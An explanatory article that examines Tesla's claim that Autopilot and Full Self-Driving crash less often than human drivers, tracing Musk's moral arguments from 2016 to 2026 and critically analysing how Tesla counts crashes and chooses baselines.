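# Tesla's argument that self-driving should be allowed because it is statistically safer than human driving

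## What does Tesla claim, and about which cars?

Tesla, an American electric car maker, sells software that steers, accelerates and brakes its cars. Since 2016 the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have argued that cars using this software crash less often per mile than cars people drive unaided, and that anyone who holds it back is therefore letting people die who could have been saved. Musk has made this argument to a Norwegian transport minister, to investors and to an audience of engineers he hoped to hire. In 2026 Tesla made the same argument to the governments of the European Union, whose approval it needs to sell the software across the bloc.

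Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so even a modest improvement in safety would save many lives. Much of the confusion in the debate arises because "the software" has meant three rather different products over the decade, and "safer" has meant safer than several different groups of cars.

### Autopilot, FSD and the robotaxis

Autopilot, the oldest of the three, reached customers in 2015. It combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intended it mainly for highways.

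Full Self-Driving, or FSD, goes further. It follows a route through city streets, stops at traffic lights and makes turns, usually without help. An attentive person still has to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. As Michigan Public's *Tesla profits have plummeted. Elon Musk remains all-in on robotaxis* noted in April 2024, Tesla had started calling the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is a more accurate name.

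Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) both sit at Level 2 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses to sort driving systems. At Level 2 the car handles steering and speed while a human watches the whole time and stays responsible. Tesla accepts this classification. In Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a blog post, the company wrote that with its Level 2 features "the driver is in control of the vehicle at all times". At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits, such as certain streets or certain weather, and nobody in it needs to pay attention. (Level 3 lies between them: the car drives, but a person must take over when it asks.)

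The third product is meant to be a Level 4 system. In June 2025 Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with human monitors in the passenger seats and others watching remotely. When Reuters looked into the service in May 2026, Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in a limited zone of Austin and had just started in Dallas and Houston. Some of the Austin cars still carried monitors. Tesla has also built the Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026) questions whether the robotaxis are Level 4, because the latest federal crash reports include five interventions by remote operators.

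Musk tends to talk as if Tesla were weeks away from turning supervised driving into driverless driving. In November 2025 he told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable letting FSD owners "text and drive", and would allow it within a month or two. Engadget's *Elon Musk says Tesla owners can 'text and drive' very soon* pointed out that he was promising at least Level 4 from a product that was then at Level 2. Reuters found that Tesla had still not allowed it six months later, and the fine print on its website still required "active driver supervision". Tesla's crash figures for FSD are therefore for cars with a driver who is supposed to be watching.

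### Crash rates and baselines

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Because the result is a tiny fraction, Tesla usually reports the inverse, miles per crash, where a higher number is better. The baseline is the group of human-driven cars used for comparison.

In the 2024 blog post, Tesla wrote that drivers using Autopilot had one crash for every 4.85 million miles in the last quarter of 2022, while Tesla drivers not using it had one for every 1.40 million. For the United States as a whole, Tesla gave a 2021 figure of one crash every 652,000 miles. By these figures, cars on Autopilot went 3.5 times as far between crashes as other Teslas and 7.4 times as far as the average American car, so the size of the advantage depends on the baseline.

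A car that goes *k* times as far between crashes has a crash rate per mile that is lower by a fraction 1 − 1/*k*. Twice as far means 50% fewer crashes per mile, seven times means about 86% fewer, and ten times means 90% fewer. The difference between "seven times safer" and "ten times safer" is therefore only about four crashes for every hundred that the baseline cars have over the same distance.

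### The claim from 2016 to 2026

Musk made an early version of the claim in April 2016, when he spoke in Norway with the transport minister, Ketil Solvik-Olsen. He said the chance of an accident was "50% lower if you have Autopilot on". According to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk* (2016), he was counting the average distance between crashes in which an airbag fired, and Tesla drivers had by then covered 47 million miles on Autopilot. He also said he thought regulators and the public would want to see billions of kilometres of driving and a meaningful margin. That seems a sensible standard, though Tesla was then a long way from meeting it.

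In May 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a tractor trailer, and some critics wanted Tesla to switch the feature off. Musk answered in July, in the second of his "master plans" for the company. He wrote that Autopilot was already "significantly safer than a person driving by themselves" and that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability. In the full passage, quoted in Nextgov's *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016), he limits the safety claim to Autopilot "when used correctly". Nextgov objected that unless Tesla opened up its data, the company could blame any crash on incorrect use. The condition also fits awkwardly with a crash rate, which includes careless drivers. Musk gave no separate count of the miles in which people had used Autopilot correctly.

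In 2016 Musk gave different answers about how safe self-driving had to be, depending on the decision in question. In the master plan, he said Autopilot would keep its "beta" label until it was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle, which IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer* put at one death per 890 million miles. He expected regulators to hold out against fully autonomous cars until such cars had covered 6 billion miles, or about five and a half years of driving at the three million miles a day that Tesla's cars were then logging. But he said on a September 2016 call that Tesla should bring autonomy to market as soon as data showed an improvement, "even hypothetically 1 or 2 percent safer". Electrek's *Elon Musk defends level 3 autonomy against Google & Volvo* reports his reasoning that, with 1.2 million deaths a year, a one percent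 improvement would save 12,000 lives. Google, Ford and Volvo had all argued against systems that rely on a human as backup, and Musk thought some companies were holding back useful features to avoid criticism and lawsuits, which he said would be "morally wrong".

Musk made the same charge against journalists. On a call with reporters in October 2016, he said that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, its writer is killing people. On an earnings call in May 2018, he called such coverage irresponsible because readers might turn Autopilot off and then die. He has a point if the crash figures are right, because a driver who turns off a protective system over a headline is worse off, but the articles may save lives if the figures are wrong. The accusation depends on the figures the journalists were questioning, so it can't be used to defend those figures.

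Musk gave the fullest moral statement of Tesla's argument at the company's AI Day, a recruiting event, in September 2022. Someone in the audience asked how Tesla judged its tolerance for risk, and whether outside parties should have a say in what counts as good enough. According to *Tesla AI Day 2022 Transcription with Whisper*, a machine transcript posted by the GitHub user L0rdCha0s, Musk replied that waiting until a car is three times safer than a person would be "actually morally wrong". Once you believe that autonomy reduces injury and death, he said, "you have a moral obligation to deploy it", even though you will get "sued and blamed by a lot of people". The most persuasive part of the argument is his explanation for the blame. People whose lives the software saves never find out, while people it injures, or the estates of those it kills, know whom to sue, so a company that listens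 only to complaints will be too cautious.

On that account, however, the company's own belief triggers the obligation. Musk cited the statistics that Tesla publishes and did not answer the part of the question about outside thresholds. Earlier in the same session, he had argued that artificial intelligence should have a government regulator like those for aircraft and cars.

Tesla's wording had hardened further by December 2023, when it responded on X to a *Washington Post* article about fatal Autopilot crashes. It put the same post on its own site in January. Tesla called it "morally indefensible not to make these systems available" to more consumers, given "incontrovertible data" that they save lives. It said Autopilot was now about ten times safer than the US average and about five times safer than a Tesla with none of the technology switched on. It attributed the crashes in the *Post*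 to driver misuse. Tesla also wrote that its customers are far safer for being able to decide when Autopilot is appropriate. That may well be true, but it means that drivers choose which miles are driven on Autopilot, which greatly affects what the crash rates can show.

Three months later, on the earnings call of 23 April 2024, an investor asked what safety threshold would apply to FSD without supervision. Musk replied that if a statistically significant amount of data showed conclusively that the autonomous car had, "let's say, half the accident rate" of a human-driven one, regulators would find that hard to ignore, "because at that point, stopping autonomy means killing people" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call*, 2024). He expected no great regulatory barriers once such data existed. He also expected cars to become automated as elevators had, replacing human operators who got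 tired or drunk.

This claim is conditional and more careful than the slogans before and after it. Earlier on the same call, in April, Musk had said it was "only a matter of time before we exceed the reliability of humans", which implied that Tesla had not yet done so. This is compatible with the January claim that Tesla was already ten times safer than the average, because the January figure described a person using Autopilot and the April remark concerned software driving alone. But listeners who heard only the headline numbers could easily miss that difference.

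In 2025 Tesla began applying the tenfold figure to FSD. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said on a July earnings call that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure at the November shareholder meeting, where Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". The figure fell from ten times to roughly seven after Tesla removed the Autopilot miles, most of them on highways, and counted only FSD. Reuters reported that a mismatch between two kinds of crash had also inflated the tenfold figure about threefold. By November 2026, according to Motorhead, Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions, which are broadly crashes in which an airbag or a similar restraint fires.

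The European campaign began in earnest on 10 April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, announced its provisional approval of FSD. Soon afterwards a Tesla policy manager, Ivan Komusanac, wrote to Swedish regulators to ask for the same. According to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), he cited American figures, claiming that cars using FSD travel seven times farther between crashes and that FSD could save 32,000 lives. In July the French minister Philippe Tabarot opposed EU approval for the time being. Musk responded on X that "delaying the approval of FSD in France will cost lives", Reuters' Toby Sterling reported.

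On 1 September, Tesla announced that FSD had recorded 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas in the five European countries where drivers could use it. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* gives small counts for April to August, with twelve collisions under FSD, three of them on highways, and 627 with people driving. The manually driven cars covered far more distance, about thirteen times as much if Tesla simply pooled all its roads to reach 4.1. Tesla's American headline figure uses a different baseline from other Teslas and shows a larger advantage.

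Other material that Tesla sent to regulators relied on surrogate measures, meaning frequent events such as hard braking that stand in for rare crashes, and contained no usable crash comparison. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined these studies for a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). All seven said the research offers no evidence for the campaign's central claim, that FSD prevents fatal crashes. By that point, in early October, seven more EU countries had followed the Netherlands in granting national approval.

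### Three different permissions

In 2016 and 2022, Musk mostly described Tesla's own duty to release what it had built. By 2026, the argument was that ministers and regulators had a duty to act because waiting would lead to deaths. The argument also came to cover three requests that need different support.

Tesla's modest request is to be allowed to sell a supervised feature. This requires showing only that a person drives better with the software than without it, not that the software drives better than a person. Mediocre software could pass if drivers reliably catch its mistakes, and very good software could fail if drivers trust it enough to stop watching. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Tesla never needed advance approval to sell Autopilot or FSD there, and the "morally reprehensible" passage of 2016 was aimed at critics who wanted Autopilot switched off.

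Permission to run cars with no driver is a much bigger request, because the software has to be good enough without anyone there to catch its mistakes. Tesla treats this as the next step. On an April 2026 call, Musk said Tesla would seek approval for driverless robotaxis in Europe after winning approval for FSD in more countries (Reuters, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, 2026). On Tesla's first-quarter call, he spoke of unsupervised FSD "anywhere in the world that it is legal", according to EVwire's transcript.

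Tesla also demands that regulators approve the system. Someone can believe that FSD (Supervised) probably prevents crashes and still think a regulator should see the underlying data first, or test the system itself. RDW, the authority whose approval opened Europe to Tesla, says that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". It told Reuters that it ran its own tests on public roads and test tracks. If that is accurate, Tesla won its most important approval so far without the regulator accepting its statistical argument.

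### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the reasoning from a published ratio to a moral duty runs like this:

1. Cars that use Tesla's software have a lower measured crash rate than the baseline.
2. The software causes the difference.
3. The result carries over to the use for which Tesla wants permission.
4. If permission would mean fewer expected deaths, those who can grant it have a duty to do so.

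These premises would imply that regulators must approve self-driving and that delaying approval causes deaths. The premises are fairly independent, so each could be false even if the others are true. The later sections test them, starting with how Tesla calculates the ratio.

Tesla's measured crash rate could be lower only because Tesla counts one kind of crash for its own cars and a broader kind for everyone else. That counting error could be fixed. Confounding, where a difference in roads, cars or drivers produces the gap, is a harder problem. If drivers turned the software on for quiet highways and off for awkward junctions, it would have a low crash rate even if it did nothing for safety, because it would be used only on the easier miles.

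Even if FSD does reduce crashes in the United States, it might not do so elsewhere. In 2024 Musk compared FSD to a person renting a car abroad, saying it would drive quite well almost anywhere and better after training on local roads. On the same call, his colleague Ashok Elluswamy acknowledged that rules differ, giving the example of China, where drivers get heavy fines for crossing a solid line to change lanes. In September 2026 a Belgian safety group found that FSD often misreads speed limits, as Claims Journal also reported. That finding doesn't refute the American crash figures, but it is a reason to doubt that they apply unchanged in other countries. Applying them to cars with no human supervisor is a larger leap still, because the figures reflect any crashes the supervisor prevented.

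The duty to permit depends on how many deaths are at stake. Let *D* be the yearly road deaths in a country, *s* the share of those deaths that happen in driving the software would take over, and *k* the factor by which it cuts the rate of fatal crashes. Permission then saves *s* × *D* × (1 − 1/*k*) lives a year. Musk's figure of 12,000 lives comes from setting *D* to the world's 1.2 million deaths, the reduction to one percent and *s* to 1, as if every vehicle on Earth had the software. Tesla's figure of 32,000 also sets *s* to 1. When *k* is 7, the software prevents six deaths in seven, so saving 32,000 lives implies about 37,000 deaths without it, which is close to the entire yearly toll on American roads. Some of the traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figure meaningless because every truck and motorcycle in the country would have to become a Tesla running FSD.

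The calculation is also only valid if *k* is a ratio of deaths, and Tesla's published ratios are of collisions. A system could avoid most ordinary airbag crashes and still do badly in the rare, high-speed crashes that kill people, or the reverse. If the sevenfold ratio did hold for deaths, and the software took over driving that now accounts for one in fifty American road deaths, it would save about 640 lives a year. That is a fiftieth of what Tesla advertises, but still enough that a regulator who chose to wait should explain why.

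## How does Tesla turn fleet miles into a safety figure?

Tesla's cars send the company their mileage over a mobile connection, along with an alert when their sensors register a crash. Tesla combines the mileage and crash data in its Vehicle Safety Report, the web page that is the source of the sevenfold claim. Most of the disputes are over which crashes Tesla counts and which cars it chooses for comparison.

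### The counting rules

Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off airbags "or other non-reversible pyrotechnic restraints", such as the explosive tensioners that tighten a seat belt. The definition draws on a federal rule about crash recorders, according to a November 2025 news report, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators, gives a "near-deploy" event as its example of a minor, low-severity collision. In such an event, the airbag computer registers a jolt too weak to fire the airbags. A scrape in a car park probably falls into neither class.

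Tesla then counts a crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault, which is sensible, because otherwise the company could excuse its own crashes case by case.

Finally, Tesla divides the miles driven with FSD on by the number of collisions. It updates the result every quarter, using the latest twelve months of data. It also gives separate figures for highways and other roads, which it tells apart by map data, lane counts and whether the road has controlled access. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, considers this distinction unclear. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) points out that it matters a great deal whether a rural state road counts as a highway, since such roads can be several times deadlier than interstates.

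Tesla makes the same calculation for manually driven Teslas, separating those with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, from those without. The cars without them are mostly early Model S and Model X cars that never had the features, so their figure shows how old Teslas fare, not what happens when the owner of a new one turns the features off.

### From the Autopilot reports to the FSD report

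Tesla began publishing quarterly figures in 2018, starting with the third quarter, and for seven years they covered Autopilot. At first the company did not make clear what it counted as a crash, and InsideEVs asked whether a low-speed bump in city traffic would qualify. Tesla later explained that it counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, including those in which Autopilot had switched off in the five seconds before impact.

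Readers still could not check Tesla's figure because, as Electrek (2025) complained in July, the company disclosed only the ratio of miles to crashes, not the number of either. Tesla also changed its categories. Until early 2021, its reports split manual driving by whether active safety features were on. In January 2023, it restated past quarters with only two groups, driving with Autopilot and driving without it.

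Tesla's FSD report of November 2025 improved on its earlier reporting by publishing raw counts, separating FSD from Autopilot, distinguishing major from minor collisions and splitting highways from other roads. It came out shortly after a co-chief executive of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, called for more data from competitors. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) recorded the first edition's figures as 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one per 5.1 million. Tesla kept the airbag threshold and the five-second window.

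The road split helps to explain why news outlets took different headline numbers from the same release. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* told readers that FSD cars had a major crash every 2.9 million miles, against 505,000 for the average driver. Koopman's account shows that the 505,000 is Tesla's figure for non-highway roads, so the 2.9 million must be too. On highways the FSD figure was 8.9 million. The overall figure *M* combines them according to the share *h* of miles on highways:

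1/*M* = *h*/8.9 + (1 − *h*)/2.9

With 64% of the miles on highways, this gives 5.1 million, the figure Tesla published. According to Motorhead, the share of miles on other roads had grown from 36% to 42% by the October 2026 edition. That shift would lower the overall figure to about 4.8 million even if the cars crashed as often as before on each kind of road. A change in the overall figure between editions therefore doesn't show that the software got better or worse.

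### A worked example from February 2026

The February 2026 edition is a good example because the counts behind all four groups are available. The first three columns of figures below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The last column shows the FSD result divided by each of the other groups' results.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | FSD goes this many times as far |
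|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| All US vehicles | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8.0 |

With 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles, FSD appears about eight times safer than the US average and about 2.4 times safer than a modern Tesla driven by a person. Over the same distance, there would be about 6,700 major collisions at the national rate and about 2,000 at the rate of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The apparent reduction is therefore 5,800 or 1,200 collisions, depending on the comparison.

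Tesla considers the smaller ratio better evidence. In the method notes to its safety report, it calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup", because both groups belong to one fleet and report through the same system. It presents the comparison with the US average as supporting evidence, but its marketing emphasizes that comparison instead. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla writes that its cars with FSD engaged have fewer collisions than those "driven without", and in the next sentence promises "7x fewer major and minor collisions". A reader would naturally take seven to be the ratio between Teslas with FSD and Teslas without it. Tesla North read it that way and reported that the sevenfold gap was with manually driven vehicles.

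In later editions, the gap has widened between FSD's advantage over the US average and its advantage over manual driving with active safety features. The first, which is the headline figure, had grown to ninefold by November. For the second, *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), published in July 2026 by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave newer American figures of 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million with manual driving, a ratio of 2.5. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million and 717,000, a ratio of 2.2. The US average covers a much older fleet and counts crashes by a different rule, and even the comparison with manual driving may partly reflect where and when people switch FSD on.

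Tesla concedes part of this point to regulators in its European file, where it states that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving complexity. It asks readers to treat the results as "observational associations", and "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". On the public page, Tesla acknowledges that its US average may be skewed in either direction, for example because many crashes are never reported to the police, but it still calls the benefit "clear and undeniable". The wording for regulators describes much more accurately what the data can support.

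### Five seconds or thirty

Most doubts about the count concern crashes missing from the 830. If the manual count stayed the same, about 180 missing FSD crashes would lower the ratio within Tesla's own fleet from 2.4 to 2, and about 1,200 would lower it to 1. If the same proportion of crashes were missing from both groups, that ratio would not change, but Tesla would look safer relative to the national average than it is.

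Tesla gives two reasons for the five-second window. It allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, and it captures cases where the system "aborts on its own shortly before impact". Without a rule like this, a company could leave out crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact. InsideEVs quoted a Tesla statement from the Autopilot years that described the rule as a way to keep its statistics conservative.

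Critics compare Tesla's rule with the Standing General Order, under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. The order covers any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the difference between the two rules in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They argued that dangerous driving by the software can force a person to switch it off moments before a collision. Their example is weak because Tesla also counts crashes that happen within moments of the system being switched off.

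The five-second window is more troubling when the driver reacts slowly. Koopman notes that people can take much longer than five seconds to perceive and respond to an unexpected danger. Suppose the software disengages in low sun while the driver is looking at a phone, and the car leaves the road eight seconds later. Tesla would not count that crash against FSD. Hazards are also often visible for longer than five seconds. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the Autopilot crashes it examined. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, more than ten seconds before. Many of these crashes would still be in Tesla's count, however, because a driver who never reacts leaves the system on.

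There is also a reasonable case that 30 seconds is too long a window for a safety statistic. A car braking hard from 65 miles per hour on a dry road stops in between four and five seconds, so a driver who took over more than five seconds before a crash has usually had time to avoid whatever the software was about to hit. In 30 seconds at that speed, the car covers more than half a mile. The federal window therefore includes some crashes unrelated to the software, such as one at the foot of an exit ramp after the driver has switched FSD off to leave the highway.

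Federal reports allow a rough check on how much the choice of time window matters. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployment from January to September 2026, all under the 30-second rule. Early in the year, Tesla owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD. At that rate, they would drive about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, or 5.7 million miles per airbag crash. This matches Tesla's own figure, but partly by luck, since the crashes appear to include Autopilot and the miles include other countries. Still, if the longer window added hundreds of airbag crashes, they should appear in this count, provided that Tesla files all the reports it should. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing its crash counts under both windows.

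### Crashes that never reach the count

Tesla can count only the crashes it knows about. According to the senators' letter, the company acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damage to a car's communication system can keep it from recording some events. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. He also cites the Benavides lawsuit, over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which Tesla claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent. When he wrote, NHTSA was investigating Tesla's crash reporting.

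The missing crashes are therefore disproportionately the worst ones. Their effect on the comparison between FSD and manual driving is hard to estimate, because crashes can destroy the transmitters in manually driven Teslas too. The bias probably favours FSD somewhat. High-speed crashes are the most likely to destroy a transmitter, and in Tesla's European file, 63% of FSD miles in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features.

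Tesla argues that it files more federal crash reports because it learns of crashes automatically, while other carmakers mostly learn of one only when a customer tells them or sues them. The argument comes from a passage of Tesla's FAQ that a member quoted in a forum thread started by the Cybertruck owner REM. It is a good reason not to rank carmakers by the number of reports they file, but automatic notification doesn't help when a crash cuts the car's connection.

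The airbag threshold also excludes crashes in which a car needs a tow truck but no airbag fires. Tesla omits these from its own count, while the US average includes them. Comparisons within the Tesla fleet avoid this mismatch because they apply the same threshold to both sides. However, some deaths may be missing from the major collisions, because a car can kill a pedestrian or cyclist without a jolt violent enough to fire the airbags. Tesla mentions in its method notes that fatal crashes with no deployment occur, involving "certain object types".

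Tesla also does not publish a separate count of deaths. According to Koopman, Tesla says this is because the automatic messages do not record whether anyone died. He replies that Tesla must report injuries and deaths to NHTSA anyway, and that it could use the records of its own insurance business. Tesla also knows when a family sues. In InsideEVs, Kothari put the human baseline at about 100 million miles per fatal crash and noted in 2024 that Tesla had offered no comparable figure for Autopilot or FSD. At that rate, 4.4 billion miles would bring about 44 fatal crashes, enough for a rough but informative estimate. This is the most damaging omission in Tesla's report, because the company's case to European governments is about saving lives.

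### Redacted crash reports

Outsiders who want to fill the gap have to rely on the Standing General Order reports. Other companies describe what happened in theirs, but Tesla routinely redacts its account as confidential business information. The senators wrote that no other company reporting to NHTSA makes a regular practice of this.

In July 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance crashes reached a monthly record of 236. Four were fatal, and none of the four had been publicly linked to Autopilot or FSD (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Three more fatal cases turned up in November (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Public records don't always distinguish the two products, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can reliably say how many deaths involved FSD.

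The redactions matter most when the cause is in doubt. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the United States in which Teslas had stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. A car might stop there because the software braked unnecessarily, the car broke down, or the driver stopped responding and the system halted the car as designed. Tesla redacted the reason. The Dutch authority's file on its approval of FSD is also closed to the public, so Europeans can't look there for the answer.

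Even complete reports would not yield a crash rate, because NHTSA does not collect mileage. The regulator describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a scorecard. Tesla's mileage figures come without crash records, so researchers have no source that includes both. Noah Goodall, who has studied Autopilot's crash figures, told The Verge that he puts "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions". Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require mileage, road type, crash severity and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact the details when the agency's chief counsel already decides what is confidential.

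## How does Tesla's record compare with that of the average American driver?

Nobody counts the average American driver's crashes the way Tesla counts its own, so Tesla had to estimate the average driver's crash rate. Its method explains much of the difference between the seven- or eightfold advantage it advertises and the 2.4-fold advantage over manually driven Teslas.

### How Tesla estimates the US average

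For distance, Tesla uses the Federal Highway Administration's yearly total of miles driven by all vehicles. For collisions, it uses NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow truck. Tesla divides the miles by the estimated number of vehicles in such crashes nationwide:

3.3 trillion miles ÷ nearly 5 million vehicles ≈ 660,000 miles

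Many of the 5 million that Drive Tesla Canada described as major collisions would not meet Tesla's definition. If two cars collide and only one is towed away, the US count includes both, even if the other drives home with just a dented bumper. Tesla counts one of its cars only if that car's own airbags or belt tensioners fire.

Tesla says in its method notes that it chose this source because tow-away crashes come closest in severity to the ones Tesla records. NHTSA's broader sample of police-reported crashes consists mostly of minor ones (about 72% in 2023 involved only property damage), while its fatality database includes only fatal crashes. Similar severity is a sensible reason to use the database, but it doesn't justify counting every vehicle in it.

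Tesla also publishes US averages for highways, other roads and minor collisions, but it inferred these figures. The federal sources have no matching breakdown, so Tesla used the proportions from its own manually driven cars. If those cars crash three times as often per mile off the highway as on it, Tesla assumes that American drivers overall do too.

This has an odd consequence. By the February 2026 figures in Teslarati's *Tesla posts updated FSD safety stats as owners surpass 8 billion miles* (2026), manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the US average. Because Tesla scales its other US averages from the same fleet, they all inherit that ratio:

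FSD's advantage over the US average = 3.3 × FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas

For minor collisions, the advantage within Tesla's fleet is a factor of about 2.2. Multiplying this by 3.3 gives roughly 7, the advertised "7x fewer minor collisions". The calculation does not use a count of American drivers' minor collisions. Tesla repeated the claim in its Impact Report for 2025, which put the minor collision rate at one-seventh of the US average (于雷 and 云飞, 2026, *特斯拉发布影响力报告*).

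Tesla defends using data from its own fleet to represent American drivers by pointing to the fleet's size. The fleet has more than three million US vehicles, with some in every state, and covers over 30 billion miles a year. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for the ways Tesla owners may differ from other drivers.

The estimated average also fell between editions, from 698,781 miles in November 2025 to 660,164 in February 2026, while FSD's figure rose from 5.1 million to 5.3 million. Tesla's advantage therefore grew from 7.3 to 8.0 times the average, and more than half of that growth came from the drop in the average.

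### Airbag crashes against airbag crashes

Human drivers' crash rate can vary greatly depending on which crashes are counted. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) used a study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Weighted to match the ages of American drivers, the results show 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 3.7 million miles. Adding other severe crashes and those serious enough to report to the police raises the rate for the same drivers to 668, or one every 150,000 miles, which is about 25 times as high.

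Tesla used a narrow definition of a crash for its own cars and a broader one for everyone else. Its "10x safer" claim of 2025 rested on figures like those Electrek reported for the first half of that year. Teslas on Autopilot went 7.44 million miles between crashes in the first quarter and 6.69 million in the second, which is 10.6 and 9.5 times the US average of 702,000 miles that Tesla gave.

Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters in May 2026. The federal data Tesla had used also identify crashes in which airbags deployed, so he could compare airbag crashes on both sides. By that measure, Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, instead of ten times as far. Two other traffic-safety researchers, whom Reuters did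 not name, checked his calculations and agreed with them. The correction was so readily available that Senators Markey and Blumenthal suggested in a letter that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure on purpose (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla does disclose the tow-away criterion in its notes, so it more likely preferred the flattering number than tried to hide how it was calculated.

Benedetti's calculation corrects the crash definition but not the other differences between the groups, and he does not conclude that the software makes a car three times safer. The Teslas are much newer, their drivers decide when to switch the software on, and the count misses crashes that happen more than five seconds after the software switches off. Reuters also reported ten researchers' more basic objection that Tesla is comparing one human driver with another, since a person is supervising the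 software.

If his result is right and airbag crashes are about a third as frequent as Tesla's US average suggests, the average American vehicle travels about 2.2 million miles between them. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features also travel about 2.2 million, so their 3.3-fold advantage over the national average, which Tesla used in calculating its other US averages, would nearly disappear. FSD's advantage over the average vehicle would then be about 2.4-fold, close to its advantage over other Teslas.

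This estimate could understate Tesla's advantage for two reasons. Tesla's count of major collisions is slightly broader than Benedetti's federal one because it includes some in which a belt tensioner fired but no airbag did. Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically, while the federal sample includes only crashes reported to the police. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the same share of airbag crashes went unreported, Tesla's advantage would rise from threefold to about 4.4-fold, although crashes severe enough to fire an airbag are probably reported more often than the average injury crash. The 2012–2014 driving study does little to settle this, because its airbag rate comes from only about nine crashes and is compatible with anything from roughly two million to eight million miles per crash.

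### Roads

Part of FSD's headline advantage comes from where people use it, according to Tesla's own figures by road type. Koopman gives Tesla's US averages from the November 2025 edition as 1.5 million miles per major collision on highways and 505,000 on other roads. FSD's figures were 8.9 million and 2.9 million, or 5.9 and 5.7 times as far. For all roads together, FSD went 7.3 times as far between major collisions, a larger advantage than on either kind of road.

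The overall figure is higher because FSD drove a larger share of its miles on highways, where major collisions are rarer. About 64% of FSD miles were on highways. Working backwards from Tesla's three US averages gives about 42% for the baseline, a share Tesla based on its own owners' driving. With a 42% highway share, FSD would have gone about 4.0 million miles between major collisions, 5.8 times the US average.

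American drivers may use highways even less. In the driving study that Goodall used, only 28% of miles were on freeways. If FSD had driven that share of its miles on highways, it would have gone about 3.6 million miles between collisions, 5.1 times as far as the average American driver. The definitions of "freeway" and "highway" differ somewhat, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates.

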